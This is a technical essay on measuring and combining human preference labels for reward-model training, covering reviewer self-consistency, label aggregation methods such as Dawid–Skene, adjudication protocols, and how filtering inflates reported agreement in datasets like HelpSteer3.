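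Each reviewer and each language needs its own plot of match rate against stated confidence. In English, labels with 90% confidence might match a colleague's label 80% of the time, while Korean labels might match as often at 75% confidence. A project that discarded everything below 80% confidence would then throw away Korean labels as reliable as the English ones it kept. These plots need a lot of data. Even with 100 labels at one confidence level, a match rate of 80% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

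Reading behaviour can be used to check a reviewer's confidence without relying on a scale. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read pairs of answers. Those who went back and forth between the answers at least twice disagreed with others more often, which the study attributes to indecision. Answers of similar quality could cause both this reading pattern and the disagreement, so the pattern is not evidence of a poor reviewer.

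### Differences in the use of scales

People use the same scale very differently. When Zhao and colleagues had specialists rate paintings from 1 to 5, the share of ratings that were 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81% across specialists, and average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. Differences between the paintings probably explain only part of this. If a language has three reviewers, an apparent cultural difference may just reflect how those three people use the scale.

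Evidence about culture in preference data is limited. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to language models and rate the answers. They point out that one person might consistently give lower scores than another either because the two use the scale differently or because the models serve that person worse. Their data cannot separate these causes, and converting each person's scores to a common scale removes the effects of both.

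Kirk and colleagues found only minor differences in scores between groups, and rescaling each person's scores did not change the ranking of the models. This is mildly reassuring, but all the participants were English speakers recruited through one crowdwork site, so the result is weak evidence about Korean reviewers using a translated scale. Self-consistency is a more useful reference in that case, because an analyst can check how often reviewers in each language who said they were "75% sure" make the same judgement when they see the item again.

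### Hidden and order-swapped repeats

A hidden repeat is a pair that a reviewer judges again without seeing the earlier label. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each reviewer's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in another session. They estimate that 5% repetition adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

They also suggest 15 to 20 repeats per reviewer, which is enough to catch only the worst cases. If a project flags anyone who repeats fewer than 14 of 20 choices, it will miss about 6% of reviewers who choose at random and wrongly flag about 9% of those whose true repeat rate is 80%. Some of the repeated pairs should have a clear winner, because when a careful reviewer finds a pair exactly equal, a forced choice will match the earlier one only half the time, as a guesser's would.

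The most direct evidence on the stability of preference labels comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies how assistants should use what they remember about a user. Ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden, and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. Choices they had first called "slightly better" were less stable than "much better" ones, as expected for closer pairs. The sample is small, and even if all 75 comparisons were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 57% to 79%.

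An order-swapped repeat shows the same pair with the answers on opposite sides. It exposes a fault that an ordinary repeat rewards:

| Reviewer | Same answer, same order | Same answer, order swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Has a firm preference on every pair | 100% | 100% |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% |
| Always clicks left | 100% | 0% |
| Clicks left on the 30% of pairs that are close | 100% | 70% |

*Tracing How Annotators Think* found no overall lean towards the first or second answer. Reviewers who lean in opposite directions can cancel each other out in the total, so each reviewer needs a separate check.

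Reviewers also differ in how stable their judgements are over time. In *Developing Consistency Among Undergraduate Graders Scoring Open-Ended Statistics Tasks* (2024), an instructor and several students scored the same work twice, about ten weeks apart. The weighted kappa between the two rounds was 0.82 for the instructor, while the 95% interval for the least consistent student was 0.46 to 0.68.

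Changes in a reviewer's labels can be systematic. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, compared one expert's readings of three Sumerian myths, made months apart. The expert divided the texts in much the same places but named the parts differently, and the new names followed nearly the same sequence, shifted by one step. The study covers only one reader, but analysts should check whether a reviewer's changes share a direction before attributing them to carelessness.

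Many projects check reviewers against an expert instead of showing them the same pair twice. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) compares the two methods mathematically and finds that repeats can be more informative if attentive reviewers seldom contradict themselves. For example, on pairs where attentive reviewers and experts each choose A 70% of the time, an attentive reviewer matches the expert 58% of the time and a guesser 50%, so the expert check barely separates attentive reviewers from guessers. Repeats separate them better if attentive reviewers repeat even 68% of their own choices. However, only the expert check can catch a reviewer who makes the same mistake both times.

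*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes testing stability by looking for circular choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The test does not require reviewers to repeat judgements, but a reviewer who always picks the longer answer would pass it.

### Why low self-consistency limits agreement

Suppose reviewer r chooses candidate A on a given pair with probability $p_r$, independently each time, and let $m_r = 2p_r - 1$. As in the expected-agreement formula for close pairs, the reviewer's two choices match with probability $(1 + m_r^2)/2$. Reviewers r and s match each other with probability $(1 + m_r m_s)/2$. Let $S_r$ be the average of $m_r^2$ over all pairs and $A_{rs}$ the average of $m_r m_s$. These are self-consistency and agreement, rescaled so that 50% becomes 0 and 100% becomes 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

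$$A_{rs} \le \sqrt{S_r S_s}$$

Two reviewers who each repeat 68% of their own choices can agree with each other on at most 68% of pairs, however similar their tastes are. If one of them repeats 90%, the limit rises to 77%. Reviewers who remember their earlier choices will seem more consistent than they are, so the calculated limit will be too high.

How far agreement falls below this limit helps to explain a low figure. In the earlier example, agreement in Korean was 60%. If the Korean reviewers repeat only 62% of their own choices, their disagreement comes mostly from unstable judgements, and the project should look for close candidates, an unclear task or tired reviewers. If they repeat 88%, their views are stable but differ, because they want different things or read a criterion differently.

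The same reasoning applies to predicting one person's choices. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years and had a language model simulate each of them. They judged the simulations against people's self-consistency, and the simulations fell far short.

### Do labels express preferences?

A reviewer who contradicts an earlier label may never have had a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues, in a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, argue that this is common enough to change how projects should collect labels. Their argument runs as follows:

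1. Training on preference labels assumes that reviewers have preferences about the answers and that the question captures them.
2. Some people answer without having a preference, because the task demands an answer. Survey researchers call these answers non-attitudes.
3. Some people construct a preference on the spot from whatever stands out, and would construct a different one if something else did.
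4. Some answers are artifacts of the question or the form, as when a reviewer misunderstands the scale.
5. A genuine preference should survive a change of time, wording or order, so inconsistency is a sign of one of these failures.
6. Inconsistency is common in preference data and does not average out.

They conclude that projects should check whether labels express preferences before deciding how to combine them.

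The evidence for non-attitudes and constructed preferences is old and strong, but it comes mostly from surveys and psychology experiments. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political question at different times were only weakly related. Later experiments found that people choose differently when they read about a "90% survival rate" instead of a "10% mortality rate". Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two concrete answers is often easier, and that reviewers probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

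The inference that inconsistent reviewers lack a preference is weaker, because inattention and close calls also produce inconsistent labels. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, but someone can pass a few checks without reading every item carefully.

### The evidence from PRISM

PRISM participants scored answers with a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a number from 1 to 100 without showing it. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for nearly identical exchanges that the same person had scored at least 15 points apart. They found 136 among 683 candidates (20%). The prompt, answer and model were identical in 44 of these, and the researchers used their own judgement to classify them.

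| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A routine reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | An answer that only repeated the prompt, scored 91 and 50 |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 | An answer agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

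These cases cannot show how common such contradictions are, because the researchers kept only those with a large gap. Kirk and colleagues had already examined 44 other cases, not selected for a gap, in which one person scored identical answers to the same prompt. The median difference was 1 point and the mean was 5.8. Most of these people saw the identical answers together, so the figures probably understate how much scores drift over time.

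The contradictory scores for identical answers may not show drift over time. Several of the examples, such as a reply to a user's thanks for investment advice, come from after the opening turn, when PRISM showed two answers from the same model together. Someone who scored two copies of one answer 100 and 50 on the same screen had not changed their mind between occasions, and was probably careless or confused.

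Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median participant was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 20%. The 56% may come from a larger pool of pairs, since one of their robustness checks has 43,933 candidate pairs at the same similarity threshold, 55% of them inconsistent. PRISM participants scored up to four different answers to each opening prompt. If the larger pool matches prompts but not answers, many of the pairs counted as inconsistent are different scores for different answers.

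### The evidence from PluriHarms

Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, chose 150 mostly borderline prompts and had 100 people score all of them for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Nobody scored a prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues picked three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent in meaning and compared each person's two scores. In 16.7% of cases, the scores differed by more than 30 points.

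A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. Average scores for two prompts about a nuclear reactor differed by 15 points, so people may have seen a real difference between them. A pair about security research is better evidence of instability, because its average scores were almost equal but 22% of people scored the two prompts more than 30 points apart.

The paper's most prominent result uses another measure. For each person and each theme of harm, such as privacy, Ghafouri and colleagues divided the variance of the person's scores within that theme by the variance expected in a random selection of their scores. They treat a high ratio as inconsistency. They then simulated panels of five people, with a score of 50 as the threshold for a "harmful" vote, and report that removing people with high ratios flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

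This ratio does not measure whether people contradict themselves. Suppose a theme has five prompts of increasing severity. A reviewer who scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 95 has a much larger variance than one who gives each about 90, but might give exactly the same scores next week. The filter also removes half of the reviewers, and those it keeps gave scores 13 points higher on average. Some verdicts may therefore have flipped because the filter removed lenient reviewers whose views were stable.

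The 18.6% figure is hard to reproduce. In the paper's appendix, 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) flip when only low-ratio reviewers vote, and 11 flip when only high-ratio reviewers vote. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7% of 150, so the published figure may combine both comparisons, but the paper does not explain it. Splitting the reviewers in half at random would be a useful control, because borderline verdicts would sometimes flip then too.

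Both analyses also concern ratings, and a person's ratings can all fall without changing which answer they prefer. The 68% repeat rate is more relevant to preference labels than either analysis, even though it comes from only ten people.

### What unstable choices can still contribute

Unstable choices can still carry information. A reviewer who chooses A 75% of the time has a weak preference for A, even though two of that reviewer's choices will match only 62.5% of the time. The majority of five such reviewers will choose A about 90% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many constructed preferences are informative in this way, and this is a good reason not to discard labels merely because they are unstable.

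The reply fails when people without a preference lean the same way. Suppose 70% of reviewers have a view, and 60% of those prefer A, the shorter answer. The other 30% have no view and pick the longer answer nine times out of ten. A gets 45% of the votes and loses, and collecting more labels only makes the wrong result look more certain. It is plausible that reviewers share a lean towards longer answers. In PRISM, scores were about 2.7 points higher for each extra 100 characters, although some longer answers were presumably better.

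Hidden repeats would not reveal a bias towards longer answers, because reviewers who always pick the longer answer will pick it again. To detect the bias, a project can show the same reviewers a second version of the pair, with the longer answer cut to the length of the other and its content otherwise unchanged, and count how many change their choice.

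## Turning several judgements into one label: voting, filtering and adjudication

Developers usually train a reward model on one label per pair, so a project that collects several judgements has to combine them. How it combines them matters most when reviewers disagree. Suppose five reviewers score a pair −2, −1, 1, 2 and 2 on the HelpSteer3 scale, where negative scores favour the first answer.

| Method | Stored label | What it assumes about a correct answer |
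|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Second answer wins | One exists and most reviewers find it, or the popular choice counts as correct |
| Average of all five | 0.4, which rounds to a tie | A correct strength exists and errors cancel out |
| Average of the closest three | +2, second answer better | Labels far from the cluster are mistakes |
| Dawid–Skene method | Depends on each reviewer's record | One exists, and some reviewers detect it better than others |
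| Discussion | The group's final label, or none | Exchanging reasons can reveal it, if there is one |
| Expert adjudication | The expert's label | The expert can see what the reviewers missed |

Which assumption is reasonable depends on why the project is asking people. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for reviewers. If reviewers extend the developers' own judgement to new cases, the correct answer is whatever the developers would have said, and the developers can overrule any label. If reviewers supply evidence about a fact, the developers have reason to take a well-informed dissenter seriously. If reviewers have authority to decide, as a representative sample of the public, there may be no correct answer before they vote, and an expert who overrules them defeats the purpose of asking them.

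A single overall preference often mixes these roles, for example when it covers both the accuracy of an answer and its tone. Coyne recommends collecting such judgements separately and combining each kind in its own way. An expert could then settle the facts without also deciding how chatty the answer should be.

### Majority votes and averages

Majority voting works well when each reviewer is more likely right than wrong and their errors are independent. If each reviewer finds the better answer 70% of the time, a majority of three finds it 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. But extra votes make the result worse when a false answer is convincing enough to mislead most reviewers. If each reviewer finds the better answer only 40% of the time, a majority of three finds it 35% of the time and a majority of five 32%.

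On matters of taste, the argument for voting is instead that the winning answer pleases more people, but the losing one may still be good. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) examines what a combined label measures when several answers to a prompt are acceptable. In that case the label measures popularity, and training on it teaches the model that the less popular answer was worse.

A project can store the share of votes for each label instead of only the winning label, but the share may be hard to interpret. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) acknowledges that, with three reviewers, a 2–1 split over a hate-speech label could be a real difference in standards or one person's misreading. Coyne prefers shares to winners when the aim is to learn a community's standards, because the spread of opinion is part of what the project is meant to measure.

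Averaging uses the strength of each preference, which can reverse the majority's choice. If negative scores favour the first answer, scores of −3, −3, 1, 1 and 1 average −0.6, so the first answer wins although three of the five reviewers preferred the second. Averaging is reasonable if a 3 from one reviewer means as much as a 3 from another. Otherwise, it gives extra influence to reviewers who tend to use the ends of the scale.

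### The Dawid–Skene method

A vote counts everyone equally. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a way to estimate each person's error rates without knowing the true answers. They had patient records in mind, where several doctors may record different answers from the same patient. For preference labels A and B, the method works as follows:

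1. Start from the votes. If two of three reviewers chose A, treat the pair as 67% likely to be one where A is truly better.
2. Estimate each reviewer's error rates from these probabilities. The pair above counts as two-thirds of an "A" pair and one-third of a "B" pair. Also estimate how often each answer is truly better across the dataset.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate the probability for every pair, giving more influence to reviewers whose labels are more informative.
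4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Let $q_i(t)$ be the probability that t is the true label of pair i, and $y_{ij}$ the label from reviewer j. Step 2 estimates the chance that reviewer j gives label k when the truth is t:

$$C^{(j)}_{tk} = \frac{\sum_i q_i(t)\,[y_{ij}=k]}{\sum_i q_i(t)}$$

The sums cover the pairs that reviewer j labelled, and the square bracket is 1 when the label was k and 0 otherwise. If $\pi_t$ is the overall share of pairs whose true label is t, step 3 is Bayes' rule:

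$$q_i(t) = \frac{\pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}}{\sum_{s} \pi_{s} \prod_j C^{(j)}_{s,\,y_{ij}}}$$

Each round fits the labels at least as well as the one before, but the procedure can stop at a solution that is not the best available. Running it from several starting points is a sensible check.

Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example in which the method overturns a 2–1 vote. Put in terms of two candidates, with A truly better in 20% of pairs, their numbers are:

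| Reviewer | Says A when A is better | Says A when B is better | Label given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 40% | A |
| 2 | 65% | 30% | A |
| 3 | 90% | 20% | B |

The product for A is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975, and for B it is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. The probability that B is better is therefore 0.0768 / 0.08655, or 89%.

Much of that confidence comes from the assumption that B usually wins. If the project assigns the letters at random, each candidate should be truly better about half the time, and the probability falls to 66%. Coding the votes by model name instead would bring the imbalance back. The method could then overturn votes for the weaker model partly because that model usually loses, which would exaggerate the stronger model's win rate.

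Using the error rates corrects for some bad reviewers. Someone who says A 90% of the time whatever the truth has no influence on the result, and a vote from someone who is usually wrong counts towards the opposite answer. If a reviewer says A for 30% of pairs where A is better and 70% of pairs where B is better, that reviewer's vote for A more than doubles the odds for B. This makes sense if the reviewer has misread the scale, but if they like short answers when most colleagues like long ones, the method counts a sincere preference as evidence for the opposite answer.

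The method also assumes that, once the true label is fixed, reviewers' errors are independent. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this the key assumption. Hard pairs violate it because many reviewers get the same ones wrong. If most reviewers reward length, the method will label longer answers as better and assign high error rates to careful reviewers who disagree. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) adds a difficulty for each item, among other extensions to the model. This helps with hard items, but without outside evidence no such model can detect a bias that nearly all reviewers share.

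Estimating each reviewer's error rates is also harder with large teams. According to *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), the number of quantities to estimate grows with the number of reviewers times the square of the number of labels. With two labels, each reviewer has two error rates. With the six scores used in HelpSteer3-Preference, each reviewer has 30, or about 192,000 across its 6,400 reviewers. The pairs in the released dataset received only about 120,000 to 200,000 labels. A project like this would first have to reduce each score to which response the reviewer preferred.

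Where reviewers have labelled enough items, the gain over voting is useful but modest. In EACL tutorial slides (2021), the method correctly labelled 743 items, or about 93%, in a task about whether one sentence follows from another. This was three percentage points better than a majority vote. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) found a gain of six to seven points, or 3.0 to 3.5 when no reviewer was adversarial, but its reviewers were simulated and voted independently, which favours the method. With three votes, giving each reviewer one overall weight did no better than majority voting, because one reviewer can overrule the other two only if that reviewer's weight is greater than theirs combined.

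Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply the Dawid–Skene method to preference labels with ties. They remove pairs whose most probable label is a tie and give each remaining pair a training weight

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tanh(s/\lambda)\right)$$

Here s runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for unanimity, with more reliable reviewers counting for more. The parameter λ controls how sharply the weights differ. With λ = 1 and equally reliable reviewers, a 5–0 vote has a weight of 0.88, a 4–1 vote 0.64 and a 3–2 vote 0.51. Contested pairs therefore keep at least half the maximum weight.

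Huang and colleagues report better results than with standard training. They describe the inferred preference as a statistical summary that need not be objectively correct. In that case, a reviewer's "reliability" is how closely they match the group's taste. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest weighting reviewers by how consistent their own judgements are instead. This protects reviewers who consistently hold a minority view, but also those who consistently make the same mistake.

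### Discussion and expert judgement

Statistical methods use only the labels, but annotators can also explain their choices. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, tested when such explanations resolve disagreements. They recruited 316 crowdworkers for two tasks: judging whether a product review was sarcastic, and whether a sentence said that a person had lived or died in a place. Workers first labelled the texts alone. Groups of two or three who disagreed then discussed the case by text chat under invented names. Afterwards, each person privately chose a final label or "irresolvable".

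Groups were less likely to agree when members attributed the dispute to personal taste, a vague definition or contradictory evidence in the text. If everyone in a group called the case subjective, the estimated odds of settling it were almost 90% lower than if nobody did. But workers gave these reasons after the discussion, so some may have called a case subjective because they had failed to agree. The type of task mattered less than one might expect, and disputes about sarcasm were no harder to settle than disputes about what a sentence said.

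Discussion also made labels more accurate on the 25 sentences with known answers. Workers who only saw that others disagreed, or who only looked again, did not improve, but those conditions had just 26 and 24 people. Groups that began with a 2–1 split did not reliably end with the majority's label, so discussion did more than reproduce the majority vote. Groups that reached agreement were more likely to be wrong when members thought the case needed more expertise, so such cases should go to an expert.

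Experts can also settle disputes among themselves, but it is harder to know whether their decisions are correct. In *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling*, by Schaekermann, Law and colleagues, three sleep technologists classified 1,920 half-minute recordings and disagreed on 29% of them. They then discussed 30 disputed recordings in person and reached a unanimous decision on every one, although they could declare a case irresolvable.

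Their decisions often differed from the original majority vote, with a kappa of 0.54 between the two. Kappa between the decisions and the individual technologists' labels was 0.63, 0.50 and 0.02. Low values are partly due to the sample including only disputed recordings, and without an independent answer, nobody could tell whether the discussion corrected the third technologist or the other two merely outnumbered them. Still, the discussions uncovered causes of disagreement that nobody could have found in the labels. One of the two most common was that the technologists had set their screens to different scales, so the same signal looked different.

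Discussion is expensive, so a project should get more from it than one label. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) proposes that the group end each discussion by writing a guideline for similar cases.

### An adjudication protocol

Analysts should calculate agreement on the independent labels, before any adjudication. The following protocol keeps those labels separate from later ones:

1. Lock the independent labels and calculate agreement on all of them.
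2. Select the pairs on which reviewers chose opposite winners, and mix in a random sample of unanimous ones. The adjudicator then cannot assume that a pair is controversial, and the project can find errors that every reviewer made.
3. Show the adjudicator the prompt, the rubric and the candidates in random order, without the reviewers' labels or the models' names. The adjudicator records a label, its strength and a confidence level.
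4. Reveal the reviewers' reasons and sources, then their labels, but not their identities.
5. Let the adjudicator keep or change the first label, or choose "no single answer". Store both labels.
6. Have the adjudicator record a reason code for the disagreement and a sentence explaining it.
7. Send a sample of the pairs to a second adjudicator, who also starts blind.

The codes below adapt the six causes that Schaekermann and colleagues offered their crowdworkers, with one added for sources.

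| Reason code | When to use it | What to do with the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric unclear | The rubric allows both readings | Clarify the rubric, then collect new labels |
| Context missing | The prompt does not show what the user wanted | Keep the split, or exclude the pair |
| Criteria conflict | Each candidate is better on a different criterion | Label the criteria separately |
| Detail missed | A reviewer overlooked something decisive | Store the adjudicator's label |
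| Expertise needed | The reviewers could not judge the content | Send the pair to a specialist |
| Different sources | The reviewers relied on conflicting pages | Show everyone the same pages |
| Personal taste | Informed people would still choose differently | Keep the share of votes |

The museum disagreement would get the code "different sources". But a code is one person's diagnosis, and the second adjudicator may choose a different one, so the project should also measure agreement on the codes.

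The blind labels also show how much the reviewers influence the adjudicator. If an adjudicator matches the majority on 60% of disputed pairs before seeing the votes and on 90% afterwards, either the reviewers' reasons were very good or the adjudicator is deferring to the majority. Reading the recorded explanations should help to tell which.

### How filtering raises reported agreement

HelpSteer3-Preference reports a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.890, calculated only on the labels left after filtering. The filter keeps each pair's three closest labels and drops the pair if those three span more than two points. A kappa this high would be remarkable for open-ended preferences if it covered all the labels.

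The labels −2, −1, 1, 2 and 2 are a 3–2 split, so reviewers agree on direction in four of the ten possible pairings. The filter keeps only 1, 2 and 2, which agree on direction in all three pairings. This raises agreement from 40% to 100%, although no reviewer has changed their judgement.

The filter would have much the same effect on any five labels. Because the scale has no zero, at least three of five reviewers must favour the same answer, and any three scores on the same side of zero are at most two points apart. The filter therefore never drops a pair with five valid scores, however much the reviewers disagree. If five people chose scores at random, their kappa, with distances based on the scores' numerical values, would be 0 before filtering and about 0.89 after it.

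If each pair had only three random scores, there would be no outlier to remove. The filter would drop 72% of the pairs, and kappa on the rest would be about 0.83. The share of pairs a project discards can therefore be more informative than kappa on the pairs it keeps.

The best real comparison comes from an earlier dataset, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), which reports kappa for the same labels before and after filtering.

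| Dataset | How reviewers gave their preference | Labels included | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Rated each answer from 1 to 5 | All | 0.389 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Compared the answers directly | All | 0.489 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Compared the answers directly | Closest three, span of two points or less | 0.843 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Compared the answers directly | As above, without pairs averaging zero | 0.878 |
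| HelpSteer3-Preference | Compared the answers directly | Closest three, span of two points or less | 0.890 |

The 0.389 is from *Diverging Preferences*, which kept all the labels and took the difference between each reviewer's two ratings as that person's preference. The rise from 0.489 to 0.843 is a cleaner measure of the effect of filtering than the gap between 0.389 and 0.890, because the reviewers behind those two figures gave their preferences differently and judged different material. The filter that produced the rise removed 10% of HelpSteer2-Preference's tasks, far fewer than it would have removed under random labelling with three scores per pair. This shows that the reviewers were not guessing, though the raw 0.489 shows it more directly.

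In the HelpSteer3 paper, Wang and colleagues compare their 0.890 with 0.878 for the older dataset. The more comparable figure is 0.843, because they kept pairs averaging zero in their own analysis. They also report 0.857 for the multilingual part and 0.894 to 0.897 for the general, science and code parts. Without the raw values, it is impossible to tell how much of that gap comes from the reviewers and how much from the filter.

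*Omni-Reward* (2025) removed 15% of its samples because reviewers reached no consensus, and reports an alpha of 0.701, but leaves open whether that figure includes the removed samples. A useful report first gives agreement on every valid label, then the number of labels and pairs removed, then agreement on the remainder.

### Filtering the training data

There is a good case for filtering out contested pairs before training, because the standard loss treats a 3–2 vote like a 5–0 vote and so pushes a model towards confident predictions that the labels don't support. HelpSteer2-Preference dropped pairs for this reason, including the 22% whose average rounded to zero.

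The benefit of filtering depends on how noisy the data are. *WorldPM* (2025) tested a related method, using existing reward models to filter preferences from public question-and-answer sites. Filtering raised a model's score on the RewardBench benchmark from 69.0 to 85.4 when it was trained on Quora data, but only from 84.4 to 84.9 when it was trained on Stack Exchange data. The filters removed pairs rated doubtful by a model rather than pairs on which reviewers disagreed, so the results are only indirect evidence for filtering by disagreement.

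However, filtering removes evidence of real differences in taste. *Diverging Preferences* attributes most disagreement in two datasets to such differences. It also finds that reward models score one answer above the other by about as much when annotators disagree as when they agree. Training on every individual label did not solve this. Predicting a range of scores for each answer worked better. It added 0.16 to a measure of how well the model detects disagreement, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

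Dropping a contested pair is also safer than dropping the dissenting labels within it. The average of −2, −1, 1, 2 and 2 rounds to zero, so a project that excludes ties would leave the pair out of training. After the closest-three filter, the pair enters training as a clear win for the second answer. A project can avoid this by using all the labels to decide whether to keep a pair or how much weight to give it. It should also keep some contested pairs for testing, or it will test its model only on easy cases.

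### The reliability of one reviewer and of an average

Projects have a legitimate way to report a higher figure than the agreement between individuals. If a dataset stores the average of several labels, its users need to know how closely that average would match the average from another group of reviewers. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts this from the reliability r of a single label:

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

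A reliability of 0.40 for one reviewer becomes 1.2 / 1.8 = 0.67 for the average of three and 0.77 for the average of five. Reliability rises because averaging k labels divides the variance of independent errors by k but leaves the variance the reviewers share unchanged.

Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, checked the formula on a dataset in which 13 people rated the similarity of word pairs. The reliability was 0.59 for a single rating and 0.95 for the average of 13. They then collected two new sets of 13 ratings for the same pairs. Single ratings from the two sets agreed at 0.574 and the averages at 0.940, almost exactly as predicted. They recommend reporting both figures, because the single-rating figure describes the labelling process and the averaged figure describes the data that people use.

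Their calculation uses the intraclass correlation, a reliability measure for numerical ratings that is equivalent to quadratic-weighted kappa. The raw agreement of 0.489 for HelpSteer2-Preference therefore implies a respectable reliability, without any filtering, of about 0.74 for a plain average of three labels and 0.83 for an average of five.

Majority votes have no equally simple formula. Suppose that on every pair each reviewer picks the favourite 70% of the time, and that A and B are the favourite equally often. Chance-corrected agreement between two reviewers is then 0.16. The Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.36 for the average of three reviewers, but chance-corrected agreement between the majority votes of two panels of three would be only 0.32. A project with six labels per pair can measure agreement between majority votes by randomly splitting each pair's reviewers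 into two panels of three and comparing their votes.

Coyne considers agreement statistics inappropriate when reviewers represent a population, since nobody expects the whole population to want the same thing. That is a good objection to demanding high agreement between individuals, but the combined result still has to be stable. If it depends on which five people answered, it is weak evidence of what the population wants.

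The formula also applies to experts. If two adjudicators agree with each other at 0.50, one adjudicator's label is less reproducible than the average of three ordinary reviewers who agree at 0.40. The expert may still be right more often, but Spearman–Brown cannot show that because it counts any bias the reviewers share as part of the signal.

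## Disagreement by task and its causes

With reason codes, a project can count how often its reviewers disagree for each reason. In *Diverging Preferences* (ICML 2025), Michael Zhang and colleagues made a similar count for two English-language datasets and concluded that most disagreement comes from individual taste, not reviewers' mistakes. Their examples are convincing, but their counts support a weaker conclusion.

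### Diverging pairs in two datasets

In MultiPref, four reviewers compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. They chose the better answer or a tie, and said whether the winner was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five reviewers per pair rated each answer separately from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues converted these ratings into preferences by treating a one-point difference between a reviewer's two ratings as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

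A pair of answers counts as diverging if reviewers preferred opposite answers and at least one preference was significant. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverge. However, MultiPref has a smaller share of pairs with significant preferences on both sides, at 11% compared with 15% in HelpSteer2. The number of reviewers and the form they filled in both affect these rates, so the rates are weak evidence of which dataset has the harder material.

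Occasional slips can make reviewers disagree on many pairs. If every pair has a clear winner and each of four reviewers independently picks the wrong answer 10% of the time, they will fail to be unanimous on 34% of pairs (1 − 0.9⁴ − 0.1⁴), mostly because of a single dissent. But slips at that rate cannot account for all the disagreement in MultiPref, because they would leave chance-corrected agreement on the winner at about 0.64, and MultiPref's quadratic-weighted kappa was only 0.268.

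### Ten causes

Zhang and colleagues developed a list of causes of disagreement by examining 100 random diverging pairs from each dataset. Three of the researchers then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset and could assign several causes to a pair.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| | Format | 20% | 32% |
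| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| | The model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| | One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| | Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False, broken or invented content | 14% | 24% |

When only identical sets of causes counted as a match, the coders' kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, calculated with partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62 respectively. The coders often identified the same causes, but small differences between rows mean little. A frequency of 20% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points even with 100 pairs.

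The list of causes also depends on the prompts, so a project with no harmful requests would need a different one. Some of MultiPref's prompts come from an Anthropic collection of harmful requests, which probably explains why refusals are a common cause of disagreement there but a rare one in HelpSteer2.

### Four disputed pairs

One HelpSteer2 prompt asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. The first answer describes itself as robust and scalable, while the second agrees to pretend and prints the server's command prompt. A reviewer who imagines a developer practising commands will choose the second, but one who imagines a student asking what such a server does may choose the first. A rubric could tell reviewers which reading to assume, but nobody can tell from the prompt alone what the user wanted.

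A MultiPref user asks, "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" One answer discusses factors such as style in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person's preference. A reviewer could reasonably choose either, and this is the clearest case of taste among the four pairs, although a reviewer might also pick the long answer without reading it.

Another user asks what to put in a video game about overthrowing the US government. One answer is a refusal, and the other is an enthusiastic discussion of the idea. Reviewers may disagree about the danger, or about whether the fictional setting changes it. If the model's developer already has a policy on such requests, the rubric should include it, because reviewers who don't know the policy will each apply their own.

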